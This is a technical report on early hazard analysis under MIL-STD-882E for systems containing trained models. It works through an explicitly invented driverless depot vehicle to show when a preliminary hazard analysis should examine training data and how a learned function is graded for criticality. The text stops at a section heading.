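# Early Hazard Analysis for Systems with a Trained Model, and When It Must Examine the Data

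## What early hazard analyses do, and what a trained model changes

In a hazard analysis, engineers work out how a system could kill or injure people, or damage property or the environment, and decide what its design must do about that. They begin early, often with little more than a concept and a few drawings, because they can still drop a dangerous idea at that stage instead of guarding against it. Defence programmes in the United States do this work under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard practice that most engineers know as MIL-STD-882E.

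When people have written every rule a machine follows, safety analysts have a specification to examine. Many machines now contain functions that a training program fitted to a collection of examples, rather than rules that people wrote. The choice of examples shapes what the machine does, and a gap in the collection can become a hazard before any safety analyst has looked at the examples.

This report uses one example throughout, and the example and its figures are invented. A driverless vehicle carries goods around a depot. A camera films the way ahead, a detector trained on images determines whether a person is in the vehicle's path, and the brakes act on the detector's output. A collision can kill. The vehicle operates 5,000 hours a year and encounters a person in its path twice an hour, which makes 10,000 encounters a year.

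### Hazard, causal factor and mishap

The Department of Defense defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. A causal factor is a failure, error or condition that brings about the hazard.

Suppose a depot worker crouches to pick up a dropped parcel, and the vehicle's detector reports a clear path because its training pictures included very few crouching people. The detector's failure and the shortage of pictures are both causal factors. The hazard is the resulting condition, in which the vehicle is moving towards a person and no signal has reached the brakes. It leads to a mishap if the vehicle hits the worker, but not if the worker looks up in time and jumps clear.

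A programme records all this in a hazard tracking system, a running file that lists each hazard with its causal factors, its risk, the controls against it and the evidence that they work. The Department of Defense's examples of causal factors are hardware, software, people and the operating environment. Training data would have to go under software. There is a fair case for this, since the standard's definition of software covers "computer data" as well as instructions, and its definition of a system also includes data. But the standard dates from 2012, and these definitions were probably not written with training pictures in mind.

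### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

Risk combines how severe a mishap would be with how likely it is. The analyst picks one of four severity categories, and a mishap qualifies for a category by meeting any one of its criteria.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
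| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing one or more working days | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Probability runs from level A, frequent, meaning likely to happen often in the life of one item, through probable, occasional and remote to level E, improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Level F, eliminated, is for hazards that have gone from the design altogether. Analysts should use representative data on rates where they have any and fall back on the verbal descriptions where they have none. They then read the risk level off a matrix:

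| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

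The depot vehicle belongs in the catastrophic column. However rare a fatal collision becomes, its risk cannot fall below Medium unless the designers remove the hazard, and the Department of Defense does not let a programme use training, warnings or protective equipment as grounds for claiming removal. A representative of the users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

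The risk depends on the number of encounters as well as the detector's miss rate. Over the hypothetical 10,000 encounters a year, a detector that misses one person in a thousand would miss ten people. Most of them might step aside, but the detector alone would not justify rating a fatal collision as remote.

Engineers choose controls in a fixed order of preference. The best option is to eliminate the hazard by design, which in a depot might mean fencing people out of the vehicle's lanes. Next is a change that makes the mishap less severe or less likely, such as a lower top speed, followed by an engineered feature that interrupts the mishap, and then a warning device. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and a programme should avoid relying on them alone to control catastrophic or critical hazards. A camera-based detector that applies the brakes is an engineered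 feature. Better training images can only improve that feature, so an analyst should consider the fence and the top speed first.

### The analyses and the reviews they feed

The standard divides the analysis into tasks, and a contractor only has to perform those named in the contract. The results feed technical reviews, which give the programme an independent judgement on whether the design is ready for its next stage. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Technical Reviews and Audits*, reviews take place when the work is complete, not on set calendar dates.

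*Safety in Naval Systems Engineering Technical Reviews (SETR)* (Gill and Thompson, 2010) describes the decision made at each technical review in Navy programmes. The System Requirements Review checks that the requirements are defined and affordable, and allows the programme to enter engineering and manufacturing development. The System Functional Review allows preliminary design to start, the Preliminary Design Review allows detailed design, the Critical Design Review allows fabrication and testing, and the Test Readiness Review allows formal tests.

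The Department of Defense ties only the requirements hazard analysis to named design reviews. For the other analyses, the table below combines the standard's remarks on timing with Gill and Thompson's checklists. Entries marked "inferred" are based on the inputs each analysis needs, because neither source assigns those analyses to a review.

| Analysis | What goes in | What comes out | When it is due |
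|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard list | The concept; mishap reports, test records and lessons from similar systems | A brief description of each potential hazard, with causal factors | Soon after the study of possible solutions begins; on the Navy checklist for the Initial Technical Review |
| Preliminary hazard analysis (PHA) | The proposed design, mishap data, energy sources, software, interfaces, operating environment, human error | An initial risk for each hazard and possible controls | Inferred: under way before the System Requirements Review. Hazards assessed by the Preliminary Design Review |
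| Requirements hazard analysis (RHA) | The hazards so far; regulations, standards and specifications | Design requirements, each with a way to verify it, for the specifications and test plans | Draft at the System Requirements and System Functional Reviews, final at the Preliminary Design Review, addressed again at the Critical Design Review |
| Subsystem hazard analysis (SSHA) | The detailed design of one subsystem, including bought-in parts and software | A check against the requirements, failure modes, new hazards | Inferred: Critical Design Review |
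| System hazard analysis (SHA) | The integrated design and its interfaces | Hazards from interactions, common causes and bad timing | Inferred: Critical Design Review, with updates up to the Test Readiness Review |
| Operating and support hazard analysis | Procedures, facilities, staffing, planned configuration | Warnings, procedures, training needs, changes to the design | Typically begins during engineering and manufacturing development |
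| Functional hazard analysis (FHA) | The system's functions, down to major components and interfaces | The severity of each function's failure, a list of safety-critical functions | As early as possible; functions allocated to subsystems by the Preliminary Design Review |

The draft and final dates given for the RHA are strictly those of a Navy document that Gill and Thompson call a safety requirements assessment. Like the RHA, it pairs each hazard with design requirements and their verification.

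The rows follow the standard's task numbers, not the order of the work. The FHA has a high number because the Department of Defense added it only in the 2012 edition. Analysts should still start it as early as they can, since they need to know which functions can kill people before they write requirements for those functions. In the *JSSSEH Implementation Guide* (2018), a companion to the Pentagon's software safety handbook, engineers define the safety requirements before they begin the detailed system and subsystem analyses, which start from the hazards in the PHA.

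For example, the depot analysts read accident reports on forklift trucks and record in the preliminary hazard list that the vehicle could strike a pedestrian. In the PHA they give that hazard a severity of 1, make a first estimate of its probability, and note some candidate controls. In the FHA they consider the function "report a person in the path" and work out what happens if the report is missing, late, or made when nobody is there. A false report might cause a sudden stop that throws the load. In the RHA they turn these findings into requirements with tests. The SSHA covers the detector's components, including any that the company bought ready-made. For the SHA the analysts consider the camera, detector and brakes as one system and look for a single cause, perhaps low sun, that defeats several safeguards at once. The operating and support analysis covers the people who clean the lens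 and restart the vehicle after a false alarm. The analysts need to update each analysis when the design changes.

### What a learned function changes

The brake controller in the depot vehicle is ordinary software. It might be required to command full braking whenever the detector reports a person. A designer assigns the requirement to a module, a programmer writes a few lines of code for it, and a tester writes a test case. An analyst worried about late braking can trace the requirement to the relevant line of code, and can trace any line back to the reason for it. Safety engineers depend on these links. Under MIL-STD-882E, they pass requirements down from the system specification to the software specifications, and for the most critical software they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code.

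The detector has code too, but an analyst would learn almost nothing about crouching workers from reading it. The code multiplies and adds, using the model's parameters, which are often millions of numbers. A training program sets their values. It runs a picture through the model, compares the output with the correct answer a person has attached to the picture, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times for the whole collection. Nobody writes a rule for crouching people, and in general no single parameter represents them. Engineers can trace the requirement to detect a crouching worker to a set of pictures, the instructions for labelling them and a test, but not to a line of code that someone could check and correct.

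Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, and use the validation set to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end, to estimate how the chosen version performs on examples that weren't used to train or choose it. Safety engineers use "validation" to mean showing that a control does its job, so the two professions can easily misunderstand each other when they use the word.

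A test result predicts performance at the depot only to the extent that the test pictures resemble the depot. Engineers therefore need to write down the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the system to work. For the depot vehicle, the ODD might include covered and open lanes, night shifts, rain, and staff in winter clothing. If the developers took all their pictures in one sunny week in July and split them into training, validation and test sets, the sets would be very similar, and a high test score would give no evidence of how the system performs in fog.

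This complicates the use of the risk matrix. The Department of Defense holds that it is "difficult at best" to determine the probability that a single software function will fail, and that historical data cannot supply it. Analysts therefore grade software by the severity of the mishap and by how much control the software has. Unusually for software, a learned detector has a measured failure rate, which comes from its test set. Whether that rate also applies at the depot depends on how the test pictures were chosen, so it can't simply be entered in the matrix like the failure rate of a valve.

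The depot detector does not change after training. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration calls such a system "learned AI" and uses "learning AI" for systems that keep changing in use. With learned AI, analysts can at least study a fixed object. If a system keeps learning after delivery, it could change so much that a finished analysis no longer applies.

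### Where the standard stands

MIL-STD-882E replaced an edition of February 2000 and predates the common use of trained models in military equipment. The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the draft's cover letter, which described the existing guidance on machine learning as "woefully lacking" and attributed this to the old premise that software is deterministic. The criticism is fair, but the explanation is slightly off, since a detector with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same picture. The problem is that nobody specified what that output should be for most of the pictures the detector will receive.

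According to Green, the draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors, but a proposed criticality index for AI was unfinished. The draft did not become a standard. In February 2021 the Pentagon's standardization authorities decided to set up a joint working group. Because federal agencies must use standards from outside government where practical, the group first had to consider whether one would be suitable. Meanwhile, a February 2022 notice validated the existing text (SAI Global, *MIL-STD-882 Revision E Notice 1*, 2022). *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it gave little guidance on hazard analysis and had no mandatory risk matrix.

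The only amendment since then is Change 1, of 27 September 2023. Its purpose was to add the protection of civilians, and it changed the foreword, the definitions and the examples of requirements that a programme must identify. None of the edits that Hales lists concern AI, the severity table, the matrix or the analysis tasks.

DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the working group's technical team had counted 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, and that six meetings were scheduled between August and October to review them. Their slides don't list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern AI. If the group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, the Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F in increments, and the group would then decide the content of an 882G.

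No 882F appears to have come out since. In November 2025, OUSD(R&E)'s *System Safety Engineering*, a page from the Pentagon's engineering office, still listed the update among the working group's tasks. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local supplement to its safety rules dated 1 May, uses the MIL-STD-882E matrix. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, listed Change 1 as the most current text in June 2026, and the reference site AcqNotes still gave the same edition in August. These sources are secondary, so a programme should check ASSIST, the database where the Pentagon publishes its standards, before it writes an edition into a contract.

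A programme manager ordering a PHA may name specific items for the contractor to examine. A data set can be one of them, so a manager who wants the training data examined need not wait for a new edition.

### Green's list of 2023

Green, a system safety specialist at the Navy's Dahlgren laboratory, gives the most direct account of how each analysis should deal with data in one slide of the talk. According to the slide, the PHA needs early interaction with the data set. The RHA and a system-level FHA are needed to justify acquiring data and metadata (information about the data, such as where and when someone took a picture). The SHA and SSHA cover the integration of test cases and model data. The operating and support analysis, along with an analysis of how people and machine work together, covers test data, simulators and training. Green also named some new analyses, including a data hazard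 assessment.

Green's slide includes no argument for any of these lines and no example of an early look at the data changing a design. A disclaimer near the start of the talk attributes the views to the speaker, not the department. The lines appear below the titles of two talks given that August, one of them a proposal by Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert to apply hazard analysis to machine learning data sets, so it is hard to tell how much of the list was Green's own.

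The order of the reviews provides part of the missing argument. If the depot company buys its pictures during preliminary design, and no analysis looks inside the detector until the SSHA, close to the Critical Design Review, the company will learn that the pictures show too few crouching people only after it has spent the money and a trained model exists. Another of Green's slides, credited to Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School, lists eleven causal factors that arise before an AI system enters service, and seven of them are faults in the data or in how people collected it. If that proportion is roughly right, a PHA that ignores the data misses much of what can go wrong with the detector. But "early interaction with the data set" requires a data set, and at the concept stage the depot company may have only a supplier's brochure.

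## Preliminary hazard analysis: deciding when to examine the data

An analyst can ask useful questions about a data set before anyone has collected it. A brochure or a collection plan usually gives the type of camera, the place and the time of day, and those few facts may be enough to expose a gap. The depot company also has some data of its own. It owns 2,000 hours of footage from overhead cameras, all of it recorded in daytime, and sooner or later someone will suggest training the detector on it. (This figure, like every other in the depot example, is invented.)

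### From the depot to the data

The PHA starts with the vehicle's work and the conditions it will work in. *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, a set of slides by Wiggins and Hume from the 61508 Association, an industry body for functional safety, puts the use cases and the operating domain before any assessment of hazards. At the depot, the analysts walk the lanes on every shift and talk to the people who work there. They record that goods move at night as well as by day, that some lanes are outdoors, that drivers cut between parked trailers, and that people crouch to pick up parcels or look at a tyre. Before opening any picture files, they also ask how the moving vehicle could hurt someone in each of these conditions.

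Next, the analysts mark the hazards that the learned function could cause or fail to prevent. They mark a collision with a pedestrian but not a battery fire in the charging bay, because the detector has no part in the fire. Marking keeps the work manageable. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, a paper about Navy weapon reviews, list 31 root causes of failure in AI systems, 11 of which concern the training data or the way people validate it. They multiply the 31 causes by at least 15 weapon functions and get at least 465 combinations to assess, which is more than any early analysis could deal with properly. The depot vehicle has one learned function, so the list stays short if the analysts add data causes only to the marked hazards.

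To add those causes, the team needs someone who knows how training goes wrong. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) suggests including a data scientist, who may recognise failures the rest of the team has never seen. The guide gives, as one example, an input outside the training data.

The team then asks what data exist and what the company plans to obtain, which amounts to asking for the detector's specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that developers define what a learned function should do by choosing a data set and a training objective. They list the questions behind that choice, including what information to gather, which sensor to use, and how to define the categories. The last question is easy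 to overlook. If the labellers draw boxes only around standing people, they have decided that a crouching worker is not a person, although nobody wrote that into a requirement.

Some of the questions will have no answer at the concept stage. The PHA should record each as open, along with who must answer it and which decision has to wait for the answer. For example, the depot's operations manager should answer "Will the vehicle run at night?" before the company commits to any pictures. Without a decision attached, that question could easily stay open until the Critical Design Review.

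### Why the conditions come first

Some safety researchers would object to a PHA that pays this much attention to data. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) advises developers to identify hazards at the level of the whole system, not its components. He takes this advice from Nancy Leveson, who defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under the worst environmental conditions. By that definition, a set of pictures is not a hazard. Leveson also holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The depot vehicle could hit someone despite an excellent detector if its brakes act too late, and it would not hit anyone even with a poor detector if a fence keeps people out of the lane.

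Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) argue in *From Silos to Systems* that current methods examine training data or models in isolation, and so miss the hazards that arise from interactions between components or from the way a company develops the system.

The practical side of the objection is probably more damaging. Suppose the depot analysts began with the 2,000 hours of footage and listed every dangerous situation they saw in it. They would list people stepping out from behind trailers in daylight but miss a worker crouching in a dark lane, because the cameras recorded nothing at night. If they then checked how well the footage covered their list, the coverage would look excellent, since the list came from the footage.

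The analysts can avoid this by listing the operating conditions first and then comparing the data with them. A gap in the data shows up as a condition with no pictures. Dobbe discusses a fatal crash involving a condition that a team could have listed without any data. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify the crossing truck, and that the system could not have done so. Anyone who had listed what happens on that kind of road would have included trucks crossing it, though the finding concerns the design and Dobbe does not discuss the training data.

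The critics leave room for data in the analysis. Dobbe suggests drawing the system boundary widely enough to include the setting that the data come from. His example is software that predicts crime. Police who already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily make more arrests there, and developers may use the arrest records to train the next model. An analyst who studied only the model would miss this feedback loop. Rismani and colleagues count the input data set among the components of an AI system. They object to studying data in isolation, but that objection doesn't apply to a PHA row that connects a kind of picture missing from the data to a collision in a particular lane.

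*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) argues that an analysis of the system alone cannot identify faults in data collection and training, although such faults may explain a hazard in the system. For instance, the paper traces low accuracy to labelling mistakes and to missing or incomplete data. It uses a method from the process industries at several levels. In this method, a team applies prompts such as "less" and "more" to each part of a design. At the level of data collection and training, "less" means too little data.

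Listing the conditions first doesn't fully solve the problem, because the analysts can forget one. Kroll and Berzins observe that a physical environment usually has an unbounded set of possible events, so no practical data set can cover them all. A list can't cover them all either. After writing the list, the analysts can check it against the footage. An analyst who watches a sample might notice drivers sitting on the kerb to eat lunch, which nobody had mentioned, and add seated people to the list for both night and day. This comparison will still miss some hazards, such as low sun dazzling the camera just as the vehicle brakes on a wet slope. That hazard comes from a combination of conditions, so the analysts have to look for it in the system hazard analysis.

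### A checklist of data causal factors

The Johnson slide in Green's talk lists seven data faults in a few words each. A phrase such as "bias in the training data sets" cannot go into a PHA as it stands, because an entry needs a condition at the depot, an effect on the detector and a question that somebody can answer. The entries below all belong to the hazard of an undetected person in the vehicle's path, and at this stage they are suspicions for the team to check.

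| Causal factor | Entry in the depot PHA | Question for whoever supplies the data |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Most of the people in the pictures wear high-visibility jackets, so the detector may miss visitors in dark coats | How many people appear without high-visibility clothing? |
| Missing scenarios | No picture shows the outdoor lanes in rain, so nobody knows how the detector performs there | Which conditions in the ODD have no pictures at all? |
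| Rare cases | A handful of crouching people appear among thousands who are walking, so they have little influence on training | How many different people crouch, and in what light? |
| Corruption | A failed transfer damages or drops some of the files, and training goes ahead without them | How does the company confirm that it trains on the files it collected? |
| Wrong labels | Labellers leave crouching people unmarked, so the training program treats a correct detection as an error | What do the instructions say about people who are crouching, seated or half hidden? |
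| Wrong associations | A timing fault attaches labels to the wrong frames, so the boxes mark empty floor | Who compares labels with pictures after processing? |
| Poor collection | The camera crew films only on quiet shifts, when few people are in the lanes | Who chose the times, places and camera positions, and why? |

The slide does not define "mis-associated data". The table assumes that it means a label or record that belongs to a different picture.

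Missing scenarios and rare cases need separate entries, even though they look alike. The team will know that it cannot test the detector in a condition that no picture shows, but a good average score can hide failures in a condition that only a few pictures show. For example, if a test set contains 1,000 people, five of them crouching, a detector that misses all five and finds everyone else scores 99.5 per cent.

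*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes how such gaps lead to failures. Limits in the training data leave the model with an insufficiency, which can produce an error on a new input, and a later processing step may or may not catch the error. The paper adds that a lack of certain classes of data can make the safety measures less effective. This is a problem for the depot because the obvious way to fix a detector that misses crouching workers is to train it on more pictures of them, and the company lacks those pictures.

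Wrong labels and corruption can do harm through a single record, and Nagy and Miller give a hypothetical case of each. In the first, a weapon navigates by recognising a turn point whose elevation is 1,500 metres, but somebody has labelled it as 1,500 feet. The label is more than 1,000 metres too low, so the weapon is likely to fly into the ground. In the second, a ship's crew downloads new training data over a connection that drops several times. The checksums, which would show whether a file had changed in transit, are missing, and the crew believes the download is good. Counting the examples of each kind in the data would not reveal either fault.

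Research supports the bias row. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which standard detection models identified light-skinned pedestrians significantly better than dark-skinned ones. Depot analysts should therefore ask about skin colour as well as jackets. The paper, written mostly at Siemens, also lists 24 "AI hazards", which MIL-STD-882E would call causal factors. Eleven of them can arise while people collect and prepare data. Several are absent from Green's slide, including an untrustworthy source, deliberate poisoning of the training set, and artificial images that differ too much from real ones. The company should raise these three with any supplier during the PHA, because it may have little chance to change supplier later.

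Not every item will apply to every system. Schnitzer and colleagues let a team of data scientists and domain experts strike an item from the list if they write down why. In their trial, on software for detecting a type of fault in power grids, they ruled out bias against groups of people because the data consisted only of voltage and current readings. That exclusion is sound, although the trial is thin evidence that the method works, as it consisted of four hours of interviews with one expert. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly allows analysts to leave out very unusual causes if they justify doing so. At the depot, they could probably justify leaving out a person lying under a tarpaulin, but not a person crouching over a parcel, which happens in the ordinary course of the work.

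### What the overhead footage can settle

The depot team now compares its list of conditions with the 2,000 hours of data it already has. It wants to know whether a camera at vehicle height will show a person crouching in a lane at night. The rows below cover the same hazard as the checklist entries.

| Condition at the depot | What the footage contains | Causal factor | Open question | Who answers, and before which decision |
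|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera looks along the lane from vehicle height | Views from above, mainly of heads and shoulders | Poor collection for this purpose: the detector will receive side views, with people half hidden by pallets | Can overhead pictures help to train this detector at all? | The data scientist, before the company counts the footage as training data |
| The vehicle works at night | Nothing | Missing scenario: no lamplight, glare or deep shadow | Which lanes will the vehicle use at night, and what lighting do they have? | The operations manager, before the company fixes the ODD |
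| People crouch in the lanes | An unknown number of cases, all by day and from above | Rare case: from above, a crouching person may resemble a parcel | Where do people crouch, and how often? | The safety analyst, before the team writes requirements for the detector |
| A person crouches in front of the vehicle at night | Nothing | Missing scenario: no picture combines the posture, the light and the camera height | Will the company obtain such pictures, or control the hazard in another way? | The programme manager, before the company commits to a data set or a ready-made detector |

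The 2,000 hours of footage include none recorded at night, and another 2,000 hours from the same cameras on the same shifts would include none either. The amount may mislead people, because it equals 40 per cent of the vehicle's working year and a manager might reasonably assume that so much footage contains some of everything.

The last row needs its own entry because filling the other gaps would not fill this one. The company could buy night pictures of people walking and daytime pictures of people crouching, all taken from vehicle height, and still have no picture of a person crouching in the dark. From the vehicle, that person may be a small, low shape lit from one side. A detector that works for people walking at night and people crouching by day might still fail on a person crouching at night, and the team could not find that out from those pictures.

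The situation is also not rare enough for the analysts to ignore. Even if only one encounter in a thousand were of this kind, there would be ten a year, and the team cannot assume from the footage that the detector would handle them. A cautious analyst would rate the likelihood of a fatal collision as occasional for now, which makes the initial risk High.

The company should still keep the footage, because it can improve the estimate of how often the vehicle will meet people. Wiggins and Hume tell analysts to ask how often the conditions that trigger a failure occur, and overhead cameras are well placed to show where people cross the lanes and how often they crouch during the day, although the footage cannot show whether the vehicle's detector will detect them.

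### When the PHA must reach the data

Green's slide calls for early interaction with the data set on every programme, with no conditions attached. A more selective rule would spare teams some wasted effort. The PHA should reach the data when all of the following are true:

- The function is learned and safety-significant.
- The hazard can arise from what the data contain or lack.
- Someone is about to make a decision about data that would be costly or impossible to reverse.

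Under MIL-STD-882E, "safety-significant" covers both safety-critical and safety-related functions. The depot team has not yet done its functional hazard analysis, so it must judge provisionally whether a function is safety-significant. That is easy for a detector meant to keep a moving vehicle from hitting a pedestrian. Nagy and Miller give the reason for linking data to criticality: they consider the code check that the standard requires for critical functions impractical for a learned one. If reviewers cannot rely on the code, they need to examine something else, and the data are an obvious place to start.

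The link between data and hazards has the broadest support, from Johnson's list, the causal model and the HAZOP-like method. It also appears in road vehicle practice. The ISO 21448 standard deals with functions that work as designed but are still not good enough. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, reports that the standard requires engineers to identify insufficiencies associated with "measurement data for machine learning". An annex also describes the need to analyse the training process. None of this ties the work to the PHA in particular.

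Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets*, propose assessing data hazards before anyone identifies or collects sources, and Schnitzer and colleagues want teams to deal with each AI hazard as early as possible. Both argue generally for examining data early. The rule given here, which uses an approaching decision as the trigger and requires all three conditions to hold together, is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it on a real programme. The argument for it is that a gap in the data does little harm while the company can still change its plans. A trigger with a date may also get more attention than general advice. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that practitioners seldom take steps to anticipate the hazards of machine learning components.

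The depot company can make decisions about data without buying any pictures. Choosing the height of the vehicle's camera is one such decision, because pictures taken from another height may then be of little use. Letting the winter pass without filming is another, as is allowing the security system to record over old footage. Buying a ready-made detector is also a decision about data, because the company accepts the supplier's choice of training data along with the product.

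All three conditions hold at the depot, so the team should examine the footage now. A data scientist and a safety analyst could do this without a trained model, probably within a day or two. They would watch a sample from each camera, read any records of times and places, and fill in the four rows above.

### When it can wait

The team can postpone examining the data if a proven control that doesn't use machine learning removes the hazard. The Institution of Engineering and Technology gives the example of machinery separated from people by a physical guard, where the benefits of AI may well outweigh an occasional wrong decision. After describing the Tesla crash, Dobbe similarly suggests that if designers cannot make the vision system detect predictable situations, they should restrict it to uses in which its errors cannot create a hazard. If the depot company fences the lanes so that nobody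 can enter while the vehicle is moving, a missed detection no longer endangers a pedestrian. The company may still want good data so that the vehicle doesn't keep stopping for shadows, but it can leave that to the developers.

The analysts should check the fence against the same list of conditions they used for the data. Someone has to enter the lanes to clear a fallen load, possibly at night and probably crouching. If the vehicle can move while that person is inside, the fence reduces the hazard but does not remove it, and the analysts still have to answer the question about the pictures.

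Other controls fall between these cases. The same guide says that many systems will need a protective layer of fixed rules to keep an AI component within safe limits. On the vehicle, this layer could be a laser scanner that applies the brakes whenever an object comes within stopping distance. Good evidence that the scanner works could justify examining the data later for the conditions the evidence covers. If nobody has shown that the scanner works in heavy rain, the analysis of the outdoor lanes still needs pictures.

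A human supervisor is a weaker reason to delay examining the data. Nagy and Miller recommend adding human involvement so that a learned function is no longer rated critical and the code check is no longer required. This lowers the function's rating, but the detector is as likely as before to miss a crouching worker, and a supervisor watching several vehicles on a screen at three in the morning would have a second or two to notice the miss and react. Kroll and Berzins cite a large literature in which human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective because they misread what the system is doing, tire of alarms or lose skills they rarely practise.

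The examination can also wait when no decision about data is near. If the depot company is still choosing between a driverless vehicle and a conveyor belt, the analysts would waste time examining pictures that the company may never need. They should still record the question in the PHA, with a note that somebody must answer it if and when the company chooses the vehicle.

A decision to wait needs its own entry in the hazard tracking system that names the control, the evidence that it works and the changes that would end the wait. Suppose the company fences the lanes and a year later cuts a gate in the fence to give staff a shorter walk to the canteen. The row about the person crouching at night then becomes active again, and the programme manager has to answer the question in that row before anyone uses the gate.

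## Functional hazard analysis: how critical the learned function is

During the PHA, the depot team had to assume that the detector was safety-significant. In the functional hazard analysis (FHA), analysts check that assumption and grade the function. The grade determines how much analysis and testing the function's software needs. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) describes the FHA as the primary analysis for setting this grade.

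### From a function to its failures

The analyst starts from a list of functions, meaning things the system does, not the parts it contains. "Report a person in the path" is a function, and the camera is a part. For each function, the analyst asks what would happen if it were absent, false, late or wrong in value, and how severe the result could be. The table does this for the depot detector. (The depot, its figures and its grades are invented.)

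| Failure mode | What happens at the depot | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Absent: no report, although a person is in the path | The vehicle keeps moving and hits the person | 1 Catastrophic |
| False: a report when nobody is there | The vehicle brakes hard; the load is strapped down, but someone walking close behind may bump into the vehicle and lose a day's work | 3 Marginal |
| Late: a report that arrives too late for the vehicle to stop | The vehicle hits the person, perhaps at a lower speed | 1 Catastrophic |
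| Wrong value: a report that places the person too far away or in the next lane | The vehicle brakes too gently or not at all | 1 Catastrophic |

The table has no column for causes because the severity doesn't depend on them. A report may be missing because the camera has failed, or because a detector with no broken parts doesn't recognise a crouching worker. An analyst used to hardware might take "failure" to mean a breakdown and overlook the second case, which a gap in the training pictures would produce.

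### From severity to a level of rigor

Next, the analyst decides how much control the software has over the hazard. The Department of Defense defines five software control categories (SCCs). The table paraphrases them and adds a depot example of each.

| SCC | What the software does | Depot example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls safety-significant hardware, and nothing else can detect a problem and intervene safely in time to prevent the hazard or mishap | The detector alone decides when the vehicle brakes |
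| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | A second sensor can stop the vehicle in some of the situations where the detector might fail |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, with redundant, independent mechanisms for each defined hazardous condition; or supplies information for critical decisions, with several such mechanisms | The vehicle moves only while the detector and an independent safeguard both find the lane clear, and the safeguard works in every dangerous situation on the team's list |
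| 4 Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap | A model predicts which lanes will be busy, and the shift planner may ignore it |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies or carries safety-significant information | A model counts parcels for invoices |

The severity and the SCC together give the software criticality index (SwCI), which is the number in each cell of this matrix:

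| Severity | SCC 1 | SCC 2 | SCC 3 | SCC 4 | SCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Negligible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

This matrix looks like the risk matrix, but the Department of Defense warns that it does not assess risk. An SwCI of 1 doesn't mean that the software is likely to fail. It means that engineers must examine the software as thoroughly as the standard ever requires. Each index has its own level of rigor (LOR), a minimum set of tasks:

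| SwCI | What engineers must analyse | Testing | Risk to record if the tasks are unspecified or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, specific to safety | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, specific to safety | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, specific to safety | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing specified | Specific to safety | Low |
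| 5 | Nothing, once safety engineers have judged that the software has no bearing on safety | None | None |

In the original depot design, the detector alone controls the braking, which puts it in SCC 1. Combined with catastrophic severity, that gives an index of SwCI 1. The false report would have an index of only SwCI 3, but the function takes the most demanding index among its failure modes.

Under the last column of the table, the programme manager must either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that somebody with the authority can accept the risk. If the depot team cannot complete the code analysis, it has to record the detector's contribution to the risk as High, however well the detector performs in tests.

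### The Navy's package robots

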